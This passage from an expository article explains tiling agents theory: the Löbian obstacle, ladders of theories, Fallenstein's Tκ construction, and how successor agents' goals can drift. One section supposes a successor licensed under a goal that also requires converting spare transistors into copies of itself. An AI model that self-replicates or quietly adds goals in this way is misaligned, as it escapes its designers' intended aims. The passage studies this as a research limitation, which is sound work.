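The grandparent's proof is this short because "build A0" is one of the actions in Acts1. A1 needs a proof of the same form whether it is making an agent, moving a paving stone or writing a number. This reflects what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the naturalistic principle, that an agent should regard itself and other agents as parts of the world and judge building an agent by its consequences, like any other action.

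Traditional models of rational action, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe them in *Embedded Agency*, treat the agent as cleanly separated from its environment and able to act on it from outside, so it never has to reason about its own internal parts. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, which assumes that its future versions will keep maximizing expected utility. An agent that sees its future self as part of the environment has to convince itself that this future self will behave well, but it can also consider designs with a quite different architecture, such as one spread over many computers with no single machine in charge.

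An agent that used separate rules for internal and external actions would need to know the boundary between itself and the world, which isn't always clear. A machine banned from rewriting its own code might still be free to build a robot that rewrites the code for it. Under the naturalistic principle, both routes need the same proof because they have the same result. Weaver does propose a restriction that depends on such a boundary, allowing the second agent only to think and not to act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its source code it may rewrite. The restriction makes the question of trust easier, but somebody has to decide which parts of the code count as thinking.

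In Fallenstein and Soares's version of the model, each action specifies both what the agent does in the outside world, such as moving a robot's arm, and the state in which it leaves itself. The agent must therefore prove the same thing about a rewrite of itself as about any other action, namely that the rewrite's expected utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least as high as that of the current default.

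The proof has the same structure as A1's. The agent reads the new code and shows that, for each observation, the new version will take either its own default action or an action that comes with a proof that it is at least as good. Because the agent trusts the new version's theory, it concludes that any action with such a proof really is at least as good. The new version therefore never does worse than its own default, and the rewrite passes if that default is no worse than the old one.

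Fallenstein and Soares also allow for a chance that the new version won't run as designed because the boundary between the agent and its environment breaks down. Suppose the current default is worth 0.50, and there is a 2 per cent chance of a breakdown, which would be worth 0. If the new default is worth 0.60 whatever the agent observes, the agent can count on at least 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.588 from the rewrite, and it may go ahead. If the new default is worth 0.51, the agent can count on only 0.98 × 0.51 = 0.4998, which is less than 0.50, so this proof fails. Even if the new version's suggester would nearly always beat its default, the agent cannot take this into account without a proof.

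## What it means for a design to tile, and where it fails

A design tiles if agents of that design can license successors of the same design, with no limit on the number of generations. The successors don't have to be exact copies. Yudkowsky's dictionary entry *Tiling agents theory* describes agents whose successors are "very similar to themselves". A successor may have faster transistors, more memory or a better suggester, since none of these appears in the licensing proof. The proof does include the successor's action criterion, goal and theory, each of which may or may not stay the same from parent to successor.

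Demski and colleagues point out that a desirable property generally doesn't tile in isolation. Any other property that the tiling argument relies on must also persist, or the argument will fail in a later generation. For example, the designer of a 2013 agent wants to preserve the action criterion, but the argument that it tiles also relies on the parent's trust in the successor's theory.

### The action criterion

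The licensing proof starts from the successor's criterion and reaches a conclusion about what happens if the parent builds that successor. For the criterion to repeat, this conclusion must be strong enough to satisfy the parent's own copy of the criterion.

The strict criterion, b → G, fails this test. A0 might stay idle, so A1 can usually conclude only that building A0 leads to "∅ or G", which is weaker than G.

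A1 could sometimes close the gap by studying the suggester. Suppose A0's suggester proposes all 81 pairs from (0, 0) to (8, 8) in turn, and A0 writes the first pair that passes the verifier. A1 might then prove that A0 will eventually write something. But this proof depends on how the suggester works, which the model is meant to let the parent ignore, and A1 would need a new proof for every new suggester.

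The criterion b → (∅ ∨ G) repeats, as in the example with a grandparent, because the proof starts and ends with "∅ or G". But each agent in that example reasoned in a weaker theory than its builder did. For the whole design to tile, A2, A1 and A0 would all have to reason in the same theory, T.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem states that if T proves □φ → φ for some sentence φ, then T proves φ. It holds for PA and for any other theory that satisfies the same three provability conditions and can express self-referring sentences.

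The proof uses a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → φ), where the double-headed arrow means that each side implies the other. In words, L amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Gödel's method of coding sentences as numbers makes it possible to write such a sentence for any φ. T then proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → φ). This is one half of the definition of L.
2. □L → □(□L → φ). Since T proves line 1, T also proves that line 1 is provable, and the box distributes over the arrow.
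3. □L → (□□L → □φ). The box distributes over the arrow again.
4. □L → □□L. If a sentence is provable, then it is provable that it is provable.
5. □L → □φ. This combines lines 3 and 4.
6. □φ → φ. This is the assumption of the theorem.
7. □L → φ. This combines lines 5 and 6.
8. L. By the other half of the definition, line 7 implies L.
9. □L. T has just proved L, so it also proves that L is provable.
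10. φ. This follows from lines 7 and 9.

The first five lines hold for every φ, true or false. Only line 6 uses the assumption, and the proof does not depend on what φ is about. If φ is 0 = 1, the result is Gödel's second theorem, because a theory that proved its own consistency would then prove 0 = 1.

### The line that fails

The assumption in line 6 has the same form as the trust premise, line 2 of the licensing proof. When parent and successor both reason in T, the trust premise becomes

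∀b (□(b → G) → (b → G))

and the box now refers to the very theory in which the parent is trying to prove it.

Suppose T did prove this. Then it would prove the instance for writing (4, 4): "if T proves that writing (4, 4) leads to G, then writing (4, 4) leads to G". By Löb's theorem, T would also prove that writing (4, 4) leads to G. A0's verifier accepts proofs in T, so it would accept this one and similar proofs for every other pair. The premise A1 needs in order to trust the verifier would therefore make the verifier approve every possible write. If A0 then wrote (4, 4), T would have proved something false.

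Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this failure the Löbian obstacle. The licensing proof fails at line 2, so A1 also loses lines 3, 4, 5 and 7, which depend on it. Adding the missing premise to T as an axiom does not help, because a theory containing its own soundness schema would prove 0 = 1. A similar axiom did help when T1 was a separate theory from T0.

The obstacle also arises in logics of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives Löb's theorem for these logics, where the box means that an agent knows or believes something. The standard logics of knowledge, S4 and S5, include the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, which has the same form as the soundness schema. The standard logic of belief, KD45, includes only the weaker axiom that an agent never believes a contradiction. Either axiom makes the logic inconsistent once its language can express sentences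 like L. According to the paper, most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy are based on one of these logics. The logics work well enough for agents that never consider self-referring sentences, and the paper proposes two replacements for agents that do.

### Accepting a proof and trusting a prover

An agent can use another machine's proof once it has checked that proof itself, but Löb's theorem prevents it from relying on a report that a proof exists.

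Weaver describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the same formal system. When the assistant reports that it has proved a sentence that would license some action, the machine has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows the result. The assistant is still useful because it saves the machine from searching for the proof. But the builder has to be present to check the proofs, which isn't possible if the assistant is a successor meant to replace it.

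The same distinction determines which successors A1 can license when both reason in T. A1 can calculate that (2, 6) achieves G, so T proves "if A0 writes (2, 6), then G". T therefore also proves the instance of the trust premise for (2, 6), since an "if ... then" statement holds whenever its second part does. The same goes for (6, 2). A1 can therefore license a successor that reasons in T as long as the successor's wiring lets it write only these two pairs.

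If the wiring also allows (4, 4), the licensing proof fails, even though A1 can easily work out that 4 × 4 is 16. A1 would have to rule out A0 finding a proof in T that writing (4, 4) leads to G. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so showing that T fails to prove even one sentence would show that T is consistent. T can't prove its own consistency, so A1 can't prove that T is consistent either.

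For this goal, a designer could avoid the difficulty by having A0 add and multiply the two numbers before writing them. A1 could then inspect the circuit that does the arithmetic instead of trusting proofs. This method works for any goal that a fixed calculation can check, but not for goals that call for general reasoning, such as showing that a machine will eventually stop whatever number it starts from.

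### A ladder of theories

The obvious response is to give the parent a stronger theory than the successor, as in the original licensing proof. Let T+1 be T together with the soundness schema for T, in the form "for every n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)". Let T+2 be T+1 together with the soundness schema for T+1, and so on. An agent that reasons in T+3 can license one that reasons in T+2, which can license one that reasons in T+1, which can license one that reasons in T. The agent that reasons in T would have to give its own successor a still weaker theory.

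The successor's theory has to be weaker than the parent's. If the successor's theory proves φ, the parent's theory can confirm that this proof exists, and by the soundness schema it then proves φ too. The parent's theory therefore proves everything the successor's does. By Löb's theorem, the two can't be equal in strength unless they are inconsistent, so the parent's must prove something more.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* gives a similar account of the obstacle in terms of consistency. It states that a parent can prove its successor's theory consistent only if the successor's theorems are a proper subset of its own. This is slightly too strong. PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" can prove the consistency of PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", even though the second theory has a theorem the first lacks, "PA is inconsistent". The subset claim does hold for a parent that relies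 on the soundness schema, as A1 does.

A parent could start with a much stronger theory. The ordinals extend counting beyond the whole numbers. After all the whole numbers comes ω (omega), followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on up to ω·2, and much later by ω² and ω^ω. The theory T+ω contains the axioms of every T+n with a whole number n, so an agent that reasons in T+ω can license a successor that reasons in any such T+n.

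But it has to pick a particular n. If it picks a million, its line of successors reaches T after a million more steps. An agent that starts from T+ω·2 can choose a successor at T+(ω+1000), and after a thousand more steps the line reaches T+ω, where an agent must again pick a whole number. The agents can pick arbitrarily large numbers, but every line of successors eventually ends.

This is because the ordinals are well-ordered, so every non-empty collection of them has a smallest member. An endless line of ever weaker theories on the ladder would produce an endless decreasing sequence of ordinals, which would have no smallest member. Therefore no starting point, however high, allows unlimited generations. This is the shrinking telomere that Yudkowsky described in 2011.

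A line of 10¹⁰⁰ generations would outlast any actual machine, which makes the limit less alarming in practice. But if leaving its own code alone counts as choosing an identical successor, an agent would have to go down a level even to justify carrying on unchanged. The successor would also be unable to prove some mathematical statements that its parent could.

### What the weaker theory cannot prove

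Yudkowsky and Herreshoff illustrate the loss with Goodstein sequences. A Goodstein sequence starts with a whole number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1. The second step writes the result in powers of 3, replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1 again. Each later step does the same with the base raised by one.

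A sequence that starts from 3 runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0 and stops. A sequence that starts from 4 seems to behave quite differently:

| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

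The numbers continue to rise for an extremely long time, but Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. Raising the base leaves the ordinal in the last column unchanged, because ω stands for the base whatever it is, and subtracting 1 then makes the ordinal smaller. Ordinals cannot decrease forever, so the sequence must reach 0. Every line of successors on the ladder must end for the same reason.

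PA can't prove that all Goodstein sequences reach 0, as Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982. It can prove this for any particular starting number, if only by listing the whole sequence. PA also proves that it can do so, in the sense that it proves "for every n, PA proves that the sequence from n reaches 0". PA+1 proves that sentence too, since it contains PA, and its soundness schema then yields "for every n, the sequence from n reaches 0". (The schema has to cover all numbers at once, since merely adding the axiom that PA is consistent would not be enough.)

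Such a difference can affect what an agent is allowed to do. Suppose an agent can switch on a device that works through a Goodstein sequence, using the two registers as scratch paper, and writes (2, 6) when the sequence reaches 0. If the device never finished, it would leave the wrong numbers in the registers. Suppose also that the starting number is the result of a long calculation that the agent has not completed. An agent that reasons in PA+1 can prove that the device will finish for any starting number, so it may switch it on. A successor that reasons in PA would have to leave the device off unless it worked out the number and found a proof for that number, and the proof might be too long to write down.

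It would be convenient to have a theory that proves "for every n, φ(n)" whenever it proves "for every n, φ(n) is provable in this theory". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether such a theory could exist. Weaver showed that no consistent theory can have this property if it includes PA and has axioms that a program can list.

His proof takes φ(n) to be "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1". Inside the theory, we can argue by cases for any number n. If n is not the code of such a proof, a mechanical check will confirm this, and its steps can be turned into a proof of φ(n). If n is the code of such a proof, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including φ(n). The theory therefore proves that every φ(n) is provable. If it could conclude from this that every φ(n) is true, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. An agent might therefore know that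 it could prove each case of a claim and still be unable to act on the claim as a whole.

### Whether the goal repeats

The licensing proof uses the successor's goal only to show that the successor's actions lead to "∅ or G". Any other goal that guarantees this would work equally well. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff concede that a successor could therefore pursue G together with an arbitrary extra requirement.

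Let R be the extra requirement, with ∧ standing for "and". The successor's rule is then

b ⇒ A0 ⊩ (b → (∅ ∨ (G ∧ R)))

If A1 trusts A0's theory, it can conclude that any action A0 performs leads to ∅ or to "G and R". Since "G and R" implies G, any such action leads to ∅ or to G, and the rest of the licensing proof is unchanged.

R could be a trivial requirement, such as that the larger number must be in the first register, in which case A0 would write (6, 2) but never (2, 6). R could also require that every spare transistor in the world has become part of a copy of A0. A successor with that requirement might devote nearly all of its effort to making copies and very little to the two registers. A1 could still license it, because ∅ and G mention only the registers.

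The draft's abstract describes tiling as a repeating pattern "including similarity of the offspring's goals". This is accurate in a limited sense, since the parent accepts every outcome the successor accepts. But the successor may reject outcomes the parent would accept, and the two may want very different things from the rest of the world. The proof guarantees that the outcome will be ∅ or G, but not that the successor will have its parent's goal.

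Differences can also build up over the generations. An agent whose goal is "G and R" has to prove that its successors will bring about ∅ or "G and R". It can add requirements, but it can't drop R unless it can prove that R will hold anyway. Suppose an agent with the goal G builds a successor that also wants the larger number in the first register, so that only (6, 2) will do. That successor builds another that also wants the first register to hold an odd number. No pair now meets all the requirements, so the last agent will never write anything if its theory is sound. Each agent in the line had a valid licence, and the outcome is ∅, which the rule allows.

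The rule gives a parent no reason to add or avoid such requirements, so the suggester decides whether to include them. A designer could prevent drift by requiring every successor to have the same goal as its parent, word for word. But this would also prohibit useful helpers with narrower goals, such as a machine that looks only for solutions with the larger number first while another looks for the rest.

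## The 2013 attempts to let equals trust equals

On a ladder of theories, a parent can license a successor only by giving it a weaker theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a parent to be able to license a successor that reasons as well as it does, and they tried several ways around the Löbian obstacle. Some change the action criterion, and others change the theory. In the draft's abstract, reproduced in the announcement *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they claim only to show "the possibility of avoiding this obstacle" and concede that the underlying puzzles remain partly open.

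### Four tests for a solution

They judge a solution by four tests. One is that trust never falls below a fixed base theory, such as PA. Later generations may lose some proof strength, but if the base theory is PA, even the millionth must still reason with all of it. The ladder fails this test because every line of successors on it eventually ends.

Under another test, an agent that expects to accept φ(n) for every number n should also accept the general statement "for every n, φ(n)". Weaver's later theorem implies that an agent that reasons by ordinary proof can at best come close to passing this test.

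The remaining tests concern reasoning that the agent has not yet carried out or checked. An agent should trust its own program, so if it works out that its code will one day conclude φ, it should be able to conclude φ now. It should give the same trust to an outside copy of its reasoning. *Naturalistic trust among AIs* gives the example of an AI that reasons in PA and comes across an automated theorem prover. The AI establishes that the prover also uses PA, then sees a useful lemma on the prover's display. Like Weaver's machine with its assistant, the AI has to find or check a proof before it can use the lemma, even though it would be natural to use it right away.

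An agent could pass most of these tests of trust by trusting everything, so a solution must also keep the original guarantee that, if the theory is sound, whatever the agent does leads to ∅ or G.

### Criteria that accept a proof of a proof

Let Safe(b) be short for b → (∅ ∨ G), the sentence an agent must prove before it performs b. A parent that shares its successor's theory can show that the successor will perform b only if Safe(b) is provable, but it can't conclude that Safe(b) is true. One might therefore try a looser condition, M(b), which holds if b is safe or if T proves that b meets this very condition:

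M(b) ↔ (Safe(b) ∨ □M(b))

Under the new criterion, the agent may perform b once it has proved M(b). A proof of M(b) might rest on the existence of another proof of M(b), but one would at first expect the chain to end in a proof that b is safe.

The chain does not have to end. By definition, M(b) holds whenever □M(b) does, so T proves □M(b) → M(b). By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves M(b) for every action b, safe or not. In the register example, the agent may write (4, 4) and lose $1000.

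T has not proved anything false here. M(b) is true for (4, 4) because T proves it, and provability is one of the two ways M(b) can be true. Logicians call a sentence that amounts to a claim of its own provability a Henkin sentence, after Leon Henkin, who asked in 1952 whether such sentences are provable. Löb's theorem shows that they are.

A second attempt avoids the circle by counting layers of provability. Here □ᵏSafe(b) means "provably provably ... provably safe", with k boxes, and D(b) is the sentence "for some whole number k, □ᵏSafe(b)". The agent may perform b once it has proved D(b). This criterion is safe if T is sound, because D(b) is then true for any action b the agent takes. That means □ᵏSafe(b) is true for some specific k, and an outside observer can remove the boxes one at a time to conclude that b is safe.

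A parent runs into trouble when it tries to license a successor that follows this rule. It can show that the successor performs b only if □D(b), but it needs to derive D(b). If it knew that the successor had used five layers, it could count six, because □ followed by □⁵ is □⁶. But it knows only that T proves that some number of layers exists, and such a proof need not provide an actual number. For example, PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" proves that some number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1, although no such number exists.

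The parent can get from □D(b) to D(b) only by trusting T's proofs that something exists. By Löb's theorem, T proves □D(b) → D(b) only for actions where it already proves D(b). Even with the extra layers, the parent still can't vouch for actions it hasn't examined.

### Separate rules for inside and outside

A third criterion does let an agent approve a successor that uses the same theory. It divides actions into external ones, such as writing to a register, and internal ones, such as rewriting the agent's own code. The condition is

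M(b) = [External(b) → (b → G)] ∧ [Internal(b) → (b → ∀b′ (b′ → □M(b′)))]

where b′ ranges over the actions open to the agent after b. An external action must achieve the goal. An internal action must leave behind an agent that performs an action only if T proves that the action meets the condition M.

Suppose an agent wants to install a faster version of itself. It has to prove the design premise of the licensing proof, that the new version will act only on proofs of M, and it can do this by reading the new code. The agent never has to infer M(b′) from □M(b′), so it doesn't need the trust premise, and the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise.

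An outside observer who trusts T can still conclude that the agent is safe. If the agent rewrites itself five times and then writes (2, 6), each rewrite has preserved the rule, so the last version has a proof of M for the write. Because the write is external, this amounts to a proof that it achieves G. Writing (4, 4) is also external, and for external actions the condition contains no box to which Löb's theorem could apply. A Henkin sentence appears if a new version can only repeat the same rewrite. T then proves that the rewrite meets the condition, and the agent may rewrite itself forever, which wastes time but does not change the registers.

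Yudkowsky and Herreshoff reject this solution because it makes trust depend on where a machine is. An agent could turn itself into a faster machine but could not build the same machine on the next table. Assembling even an exact copy of itself from spare transistors is an external action, so the agent must prove that building the copy achieves the goal. That requires trusting the copy's proofs, and the obstacle returns.

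In Fallenstein's 2012 game, Professor Quirrell shows the player a program. The player can double the current score, but that program then makes the player's next move. If a program ever chooses to self-destruct, the player loses everything. One solution proposed in the comments on *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* is a program that contains a description of its own code and doubles the score only if it can prove that the next program is equivalent to itself. Yudkowsky replied that every such approach he and Herreshoff had examined treated self-modification differently from action in the environment. A copy the agent built in the environment would not get the special treatment, and the agent could no longer judge actions simply by their predicted consequences.

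The last complaint applies to the split criterion, whose second half places no condition on the registers. A rewrite that heated the circuits enough to change a stored number would pass, as long as the new code followed the rule. A designer could add a clause about side effects, but would still have to specify which machines are internal. Attaching a new processor, for example, turns part of the outside world into part of the agent.

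Yudkowsky also objected that a parent might trust its successor only because it already knew the successor's whole strategy, in which case the successor could not be smarter than the parent. Another participant answered with a version of the game in which each program arrives encrypted. Decryption takes longer every round, and only the later programs have enough time for it. The first program can't work out what most of its successors will do, yet the test for equivalence still works. This answers the objection, at least in the game, but an outside copy is still not trusted.

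### Safe for κ more steps

Fallenstein's proposal changes the theory instead. Its name, parametric polymorphism, comes from programming languages in which a single piece of code can handle many types of data. For example, a function that returns its input unchanged can work on numbers, on lists or on itself. Fallenstein wanted a theory that could similarly be read as being at any level of the ladder. The version that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff took up is close to Fallenstein's second attempt, in *How to cheat Löb's Theorem*.

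The construction starts from a base theory such as PA and adds a constant, κ (kappa), which stands for some whole number. No axiom gives its value. Call the new theory Tκ, and write □κφ for "Tκ proves φ". For each sentence φ, Tκ has the axiom

κ > 0 → (□κφ → φ⁻)

where φ⁻ is φ with κ − 1 in place of every κ. If φ states that a machine will run safely for κ steps, then φ⁻ states that it will run safely for κ − 1 steps. So if κ is positive and Tκ proves that the machine is safe for κ steps, it is safe for κ − 1. As with the soundness schema, a slightly stronger form covers "for every n, φ(n)" at once.

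Herreshoff raised the worry that, in the earlier version, Löb's theorem would let Tκ prove 0 = 1. The sentence 0 = 1 does not contain κ, so replacing κ with κ − 1 leaves it unchanged, and Tκ therefore has the axiom "if κ > 0 and Tκ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Löb's theorem does not apply, because the axiom has the condition κ > 0, which Tκ cannot prove. Adding the axiom κ = 12 would give a theory that proves Tκ consistent but does not prove its own consistency.

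### Why the theory is sound

All the axioms of Tκ are true of the ordinary whole numbers, whatever number κ stands for. The proof is by induction on the value of κ.

If κ is 0, the new axioms are true because their condition, κ > 0, is false. Now suppose the axioms are all true when κ is n, and consider the case where κ is n + 1. If Tκ proves φ, then φ is true when κ is n, because valid reasoning from true axioms leads to true conclusions. When κ is n + 1, φ⁻ means the same as φ does when κ is n, because κ − 1 is then n. So φ⁻ is true, as the axiom requires. The sentence "Tκ proves φ" doesn't change with the value of κ, because it refers to φ only by its code number.

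This argument is made outside Tκ and relies on κ being one of the standard numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. (The axioms of PA are also true of some other structures, which contain further "numbers" after all of these.) An agent reasoning in Tκ can't use the argument to conclude that its own theory is sound.

### A successor built at time 0

To use this theory, the agent needs a criterion with a clock. Let OK(τ) mean that at time τ the registers hold either their starting numbers or a correct pair. Apart from some notation, the rule for an action b at time t is

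b ⇒ A ⊩ (b → ∀τ (t ≤ τ ≤ t + κ → OK(τ)))

The agent may perform b only if it has proved that b will keep the registers in an acceptable state from now until κ steps from now.

Suppose A1 can build A0 at time 0, A0 can first act at time 1, and both reason in Tκ. By inspecting A0, A1 establishes that A0 acts only on a proof of the required kind. It then applies the axiom, which costs it one step:

| | For any positive κ | If κ is 3 |
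|---|---|---|
| A0 must prove that its action at time 1 is safe until | 1 + κ | 4 |
| A1 can conclude that this action is safe until | 1 + (κ − 1) = κ | 3 |
| A1 must prove that building A0 at time 0 is safe until | 0 + κ = κ | 3 |

A1 loses a step by trusting A0's proof, but A0 acts one step later, so its proof extends one step further into the future. The two effects cancel, so A1 can prove exactly what its own rule requires. If A0 waits until time 2, its proof must cover everything up to time 5, and A1 can conclude that the action is safe until time 4, which is more than it needs. The idle premise guarantees that the registers don't change until A0 acts.

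A1 doesn't know that κ is 3, so it also has to allow for κ being 0. In that case the axiom doesn't help, but A1's rule requires only that the registers be acceptable at time 0. A1 can check this by confirming that building A0 doesn't disturb them. It has now covered every value of κ and may build A0.

If A0 builds another agent at time 1, the calculation is the same with each time increased by one. The new agent can first act at time 2 and must prove safety until time 5, from which A0 concludes safety until time 4, as its rule requires. κ stays at 3 throughout. The κ − 1 appears only in what a parent infers from its successor's proofs. The successor has the same theory as its parent, whereas on the ladder the successor's theory is weaker.

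The guarantee extends beyond three steps because a proof in Tκ is valid for every value of κ. To check whether an action at time 0 is safe at time 1,000,000, one can set κ to a million in the same proof. For a condition like OK, which must hold at each moment, the guarantee therefore covers the whole future.

The agent can also approve a successor without simulating it. The AI in *How to cheat Löb's Theorem* examines the first 3^^^3 theorems of its theory, a number too large to write out in full. If one of them is that the proposed program is safe for κ steps (the post writes K for κ), the AI doubles the score. A short proof shows that this AI will accept itself. The proof relies only on the fact that the AI never accepts a program without a proof, so its length doesn't depend on how many theorems the AI examines.

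### Why it is still a poor account of belief

The construction passes the test of a base theory because every agent in the line reasons in Tκ, which includes all of PA. An agent can also trust an outside copy no less than its own future reasoning. If a theorem prover that uses Tκ displays a lemma φ, the agent can conclude that φ⁻ holds if κ is positive, and it can infer no more than that from knowing it will prove φ itself.

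That condition makes the agent's beliefs odd. For example, Tκ proves that it can prove each case of Goodstein's theorem, which PA can't prove in general. Its axiom then yields "if κ > 0, every Goodstein sequence reaches 0". Tκ can't prove the theorem without the condition, because replacing κ with 0 throughout such a proof would make the new axioms trivial and leave a proof in PA, which doesn't exist. The agent therefore makes a fact about number sequences depend on an unrelated constant, and it fails the test of coherent general beliefs.

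Yudkowsky and Herreshoff accept the construction as a technical success but don't offer it as a description of what a rational agent would believe. It is unclear what κ stands for in the agent's world or what it would mean to believe Tκ. People outside the system can set κ as high as they like, but the agent can't even assume that it is above 0. If a designer added κ > 0 as an axiom, the agent could trust a successor that reasons in plain Tκ but not one that shared the new axiom, so the successor would again be weaker than its parent.

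### Theories that descend forever

The draft's other construction is an endless sequence of theories, each extending PA and containing the soundness schema for the next, so an agent can always license a successor that uses the next theory and trust never falls below PA. Each theory is defined in terms of a later one, and Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* reports a proof that exactly one sequence fits this definition. The simplest version is inconsistent, because each theory can prove that its proofs also work in the next one, which makes the soundness schema for the next theory amount to a soundness schema for itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired this by letting the nth theory use its schema only if n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. PA can check this for any particular n but can't prove it for all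 n, which blocks the inconsistency. However, each repaired theory proves that some n does code such a contradiction, and hence that ZF is inconsistent, which mathematicians generally believe is false. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* calls the draft's theories consistent but unsound, and constructs sound ones that prove only the consistency of their successors. According to Łełyk and Walsh's *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025), no program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong, 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next 2-consistent. Since 2-consistency is stronger than consistency but weaker than soundness, this rules out a sound sequence in which each theory has the full soundness schema for the next.

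## The assumptions the model rests on

All of these repairs concern what an agent can prove about another agent's proofs. They leave the world as simple as before, and the licensing proof needs that simplicity too. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, a wiki entry, describes the setting as a deterministic logical system whose agents share the same axioms. The model makes seven main idealizations:

| Idealization | Where the model uses it | What fails without it | What the draft offers instead |
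|---|---|---|---|
| A known, deterministic world | A0 works out what a write will do, and A1 works out what happens if A0 stays idle | Neither can prove anything that depends on facts it has not observed | Sensors for unknown facts, and a crude treatment of chance |
| True axioms | The step from "T0 proves it" to "it is so" | An agent can follow its rule exactly and still do damage | Nothing, since a proof is only as good as its axioms |
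| Code that a parent can verify by reading it | The design premise | A hidden flaw can let an unproved action through | A verifier simple enough to inspect, which guards a suggester that nobody needs to inspect |
| A harmless, recognisable null outcome | The idle premise, and the ∅ in the action criterion | An idle successor may do damage, so the parent cannot license it | Nothing general, so a designer has to define ∅ for each case |
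| "If ... then" in place of causation | The sentence b → (∅ ∨ G) | A proof of that sentence may say nothing about what b would cause | No separate account of causes |
| Unlimited proof search | Any hope that A0 will find a useful action | A0 may run out of time and do nothing | Proof checking, which is cheap, but no good rule for using limited time |
| A yes-or-no goal | The last line of the licensing proof, where every outcome is either acceptable or not | The agent cannot prefer a very good outcome to a barely acceptable one | Satisficing, maximizing and meliorizing, none of which it endorses |

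Some of these assumptions matter more for usefulness than for safety. If A0 runs out of time before it finds a proof about (2, 6), the registers stay at 0, which the rule allows. Using "if ... then" in place of causation is also fairly safe. Suppose A0 has no wire that could carry a 4 to either register. Its theory then proves that A0 never writes (4, 4). An "if ... then" with a false first part is true, so the theory also proves that if A0 writes (4, 4), G results. The rule therefore permits a write that would cost $1000. But if the theory is sound, A0 never makes that write, so the permission has no effect.

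Yudkowsky argues in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* that the model fits reality best inside a computer chip, where an AI would carry out at least its early self-modifications. Chips use energy to keep every memory cell clearly at 0 or 1, so they behave almost like the deterministic world of the model. He concedes that first-order logic, which the model uses, is a poor fit for most environments outside a chip.

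### Why proof rather than testing

Yudkowsky wanted the risk of disaster not to grow with each rewrite. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting an AI's goals, the chance that the goals survive is about 37 per cent after a million rewrites and about 1 in 22,000 after ten million. An AI that makes only rewrites it has proved safe runs the risk that its axioms are false, but if they are true, so is everything it validly proves from them. If the chance that the axioms are false is one in a million, it is still one in a million after ten million rewrites.

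A reader of the announcement replied that the total risk can stay very small without any proofs if the risk at each stage falls fast enough. If the chances of failure at successive stages are 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, the total is about 1.1 per cent. Another reader asked what would make the chances fall like that.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, suggested borrowing from the theory of martingales, random processes whose expected next value equals their present value. Fallenstein illustrated the idea with a civilization that controls a share X of the universe's resources, where X lies between 0 and 1 and can never recover from 0. If X is 0.9 now and the civilization follows a strategy under which its expected share never falls, the expected share at any later time is at least 0.9. Since the share can't exceed 1, the chance that it is above 0 is also at least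 90 per cent, however many risky steps the civilization takes. For an AI, X would be some measure of how well it is working, with 0 for a catastrophe.

Fallenstein thought this mostly restated the problem, because it doesn't explain how to find such a strategy. Steinhardt answered that the restatement suggests taking a risk only when the agent expects to learn enough from it to reduce later risks. Yudkowsky couldn't see where the initial statistical guarantees would come from.

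He explained this doubt more fully that October, in a conversation with Steinhardt and others recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). After a thousand good draws from a barrel, he would trust the next one if every draw was independent and from the same barrel. But an action in the real world is not drawn from the same barrel as ten thousand successes in simulation. He said he would gladly accept a 99.999 per cent guarantee for an AI but doubted that statistical testing could reach even 90 per cent. Steinhardt agreed that a superintelligence needs more safety work than a Mars rover, but he didn't want that work to rely entirely on formal proof. Muehlhauser pictured a mix of proofs of some properties, statistical tests of some parts, and spare hardware in case cosmic rays upset a circuit.

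Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when the axioms stay the same from one rewrite to the next. But an agent that observes its surroundings keeps adding new premises, any of which could be wrong.

### Sensors

Suppose a dial next to the registers shows 7, 8 or 13. G is now the condition that the numbers in the registers multiply to 12 and add up to the number on the dial. The right pair is (3, 4) if the dial shows 7, (2, 6) if it shows 8 and (1, 12) if it shows 13. The dial never moves, but A1 can't see it, so A1 wants to build an A0 with a sensor.

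If A0 sees an 8, it can prove that writing (2, 6) leads to G. This proof uses the reading as an extra axiom, which A1 doesn't have. A1 trusts the theorems of T0, but "if A0 writes (2, 6), then G" isn't one of them. For all A1 knows, the dial shows 7 and writing (2, 6) would be a $1000 mistake.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff amend the action criterion so that the reading becomes part of what A0 has to prove. If s is the sentence that the sensor is in the state A0 has observed, the amended rule is

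b ⇒ A0 ⊩ ((s ∧ b) → (∅ ∨ G))

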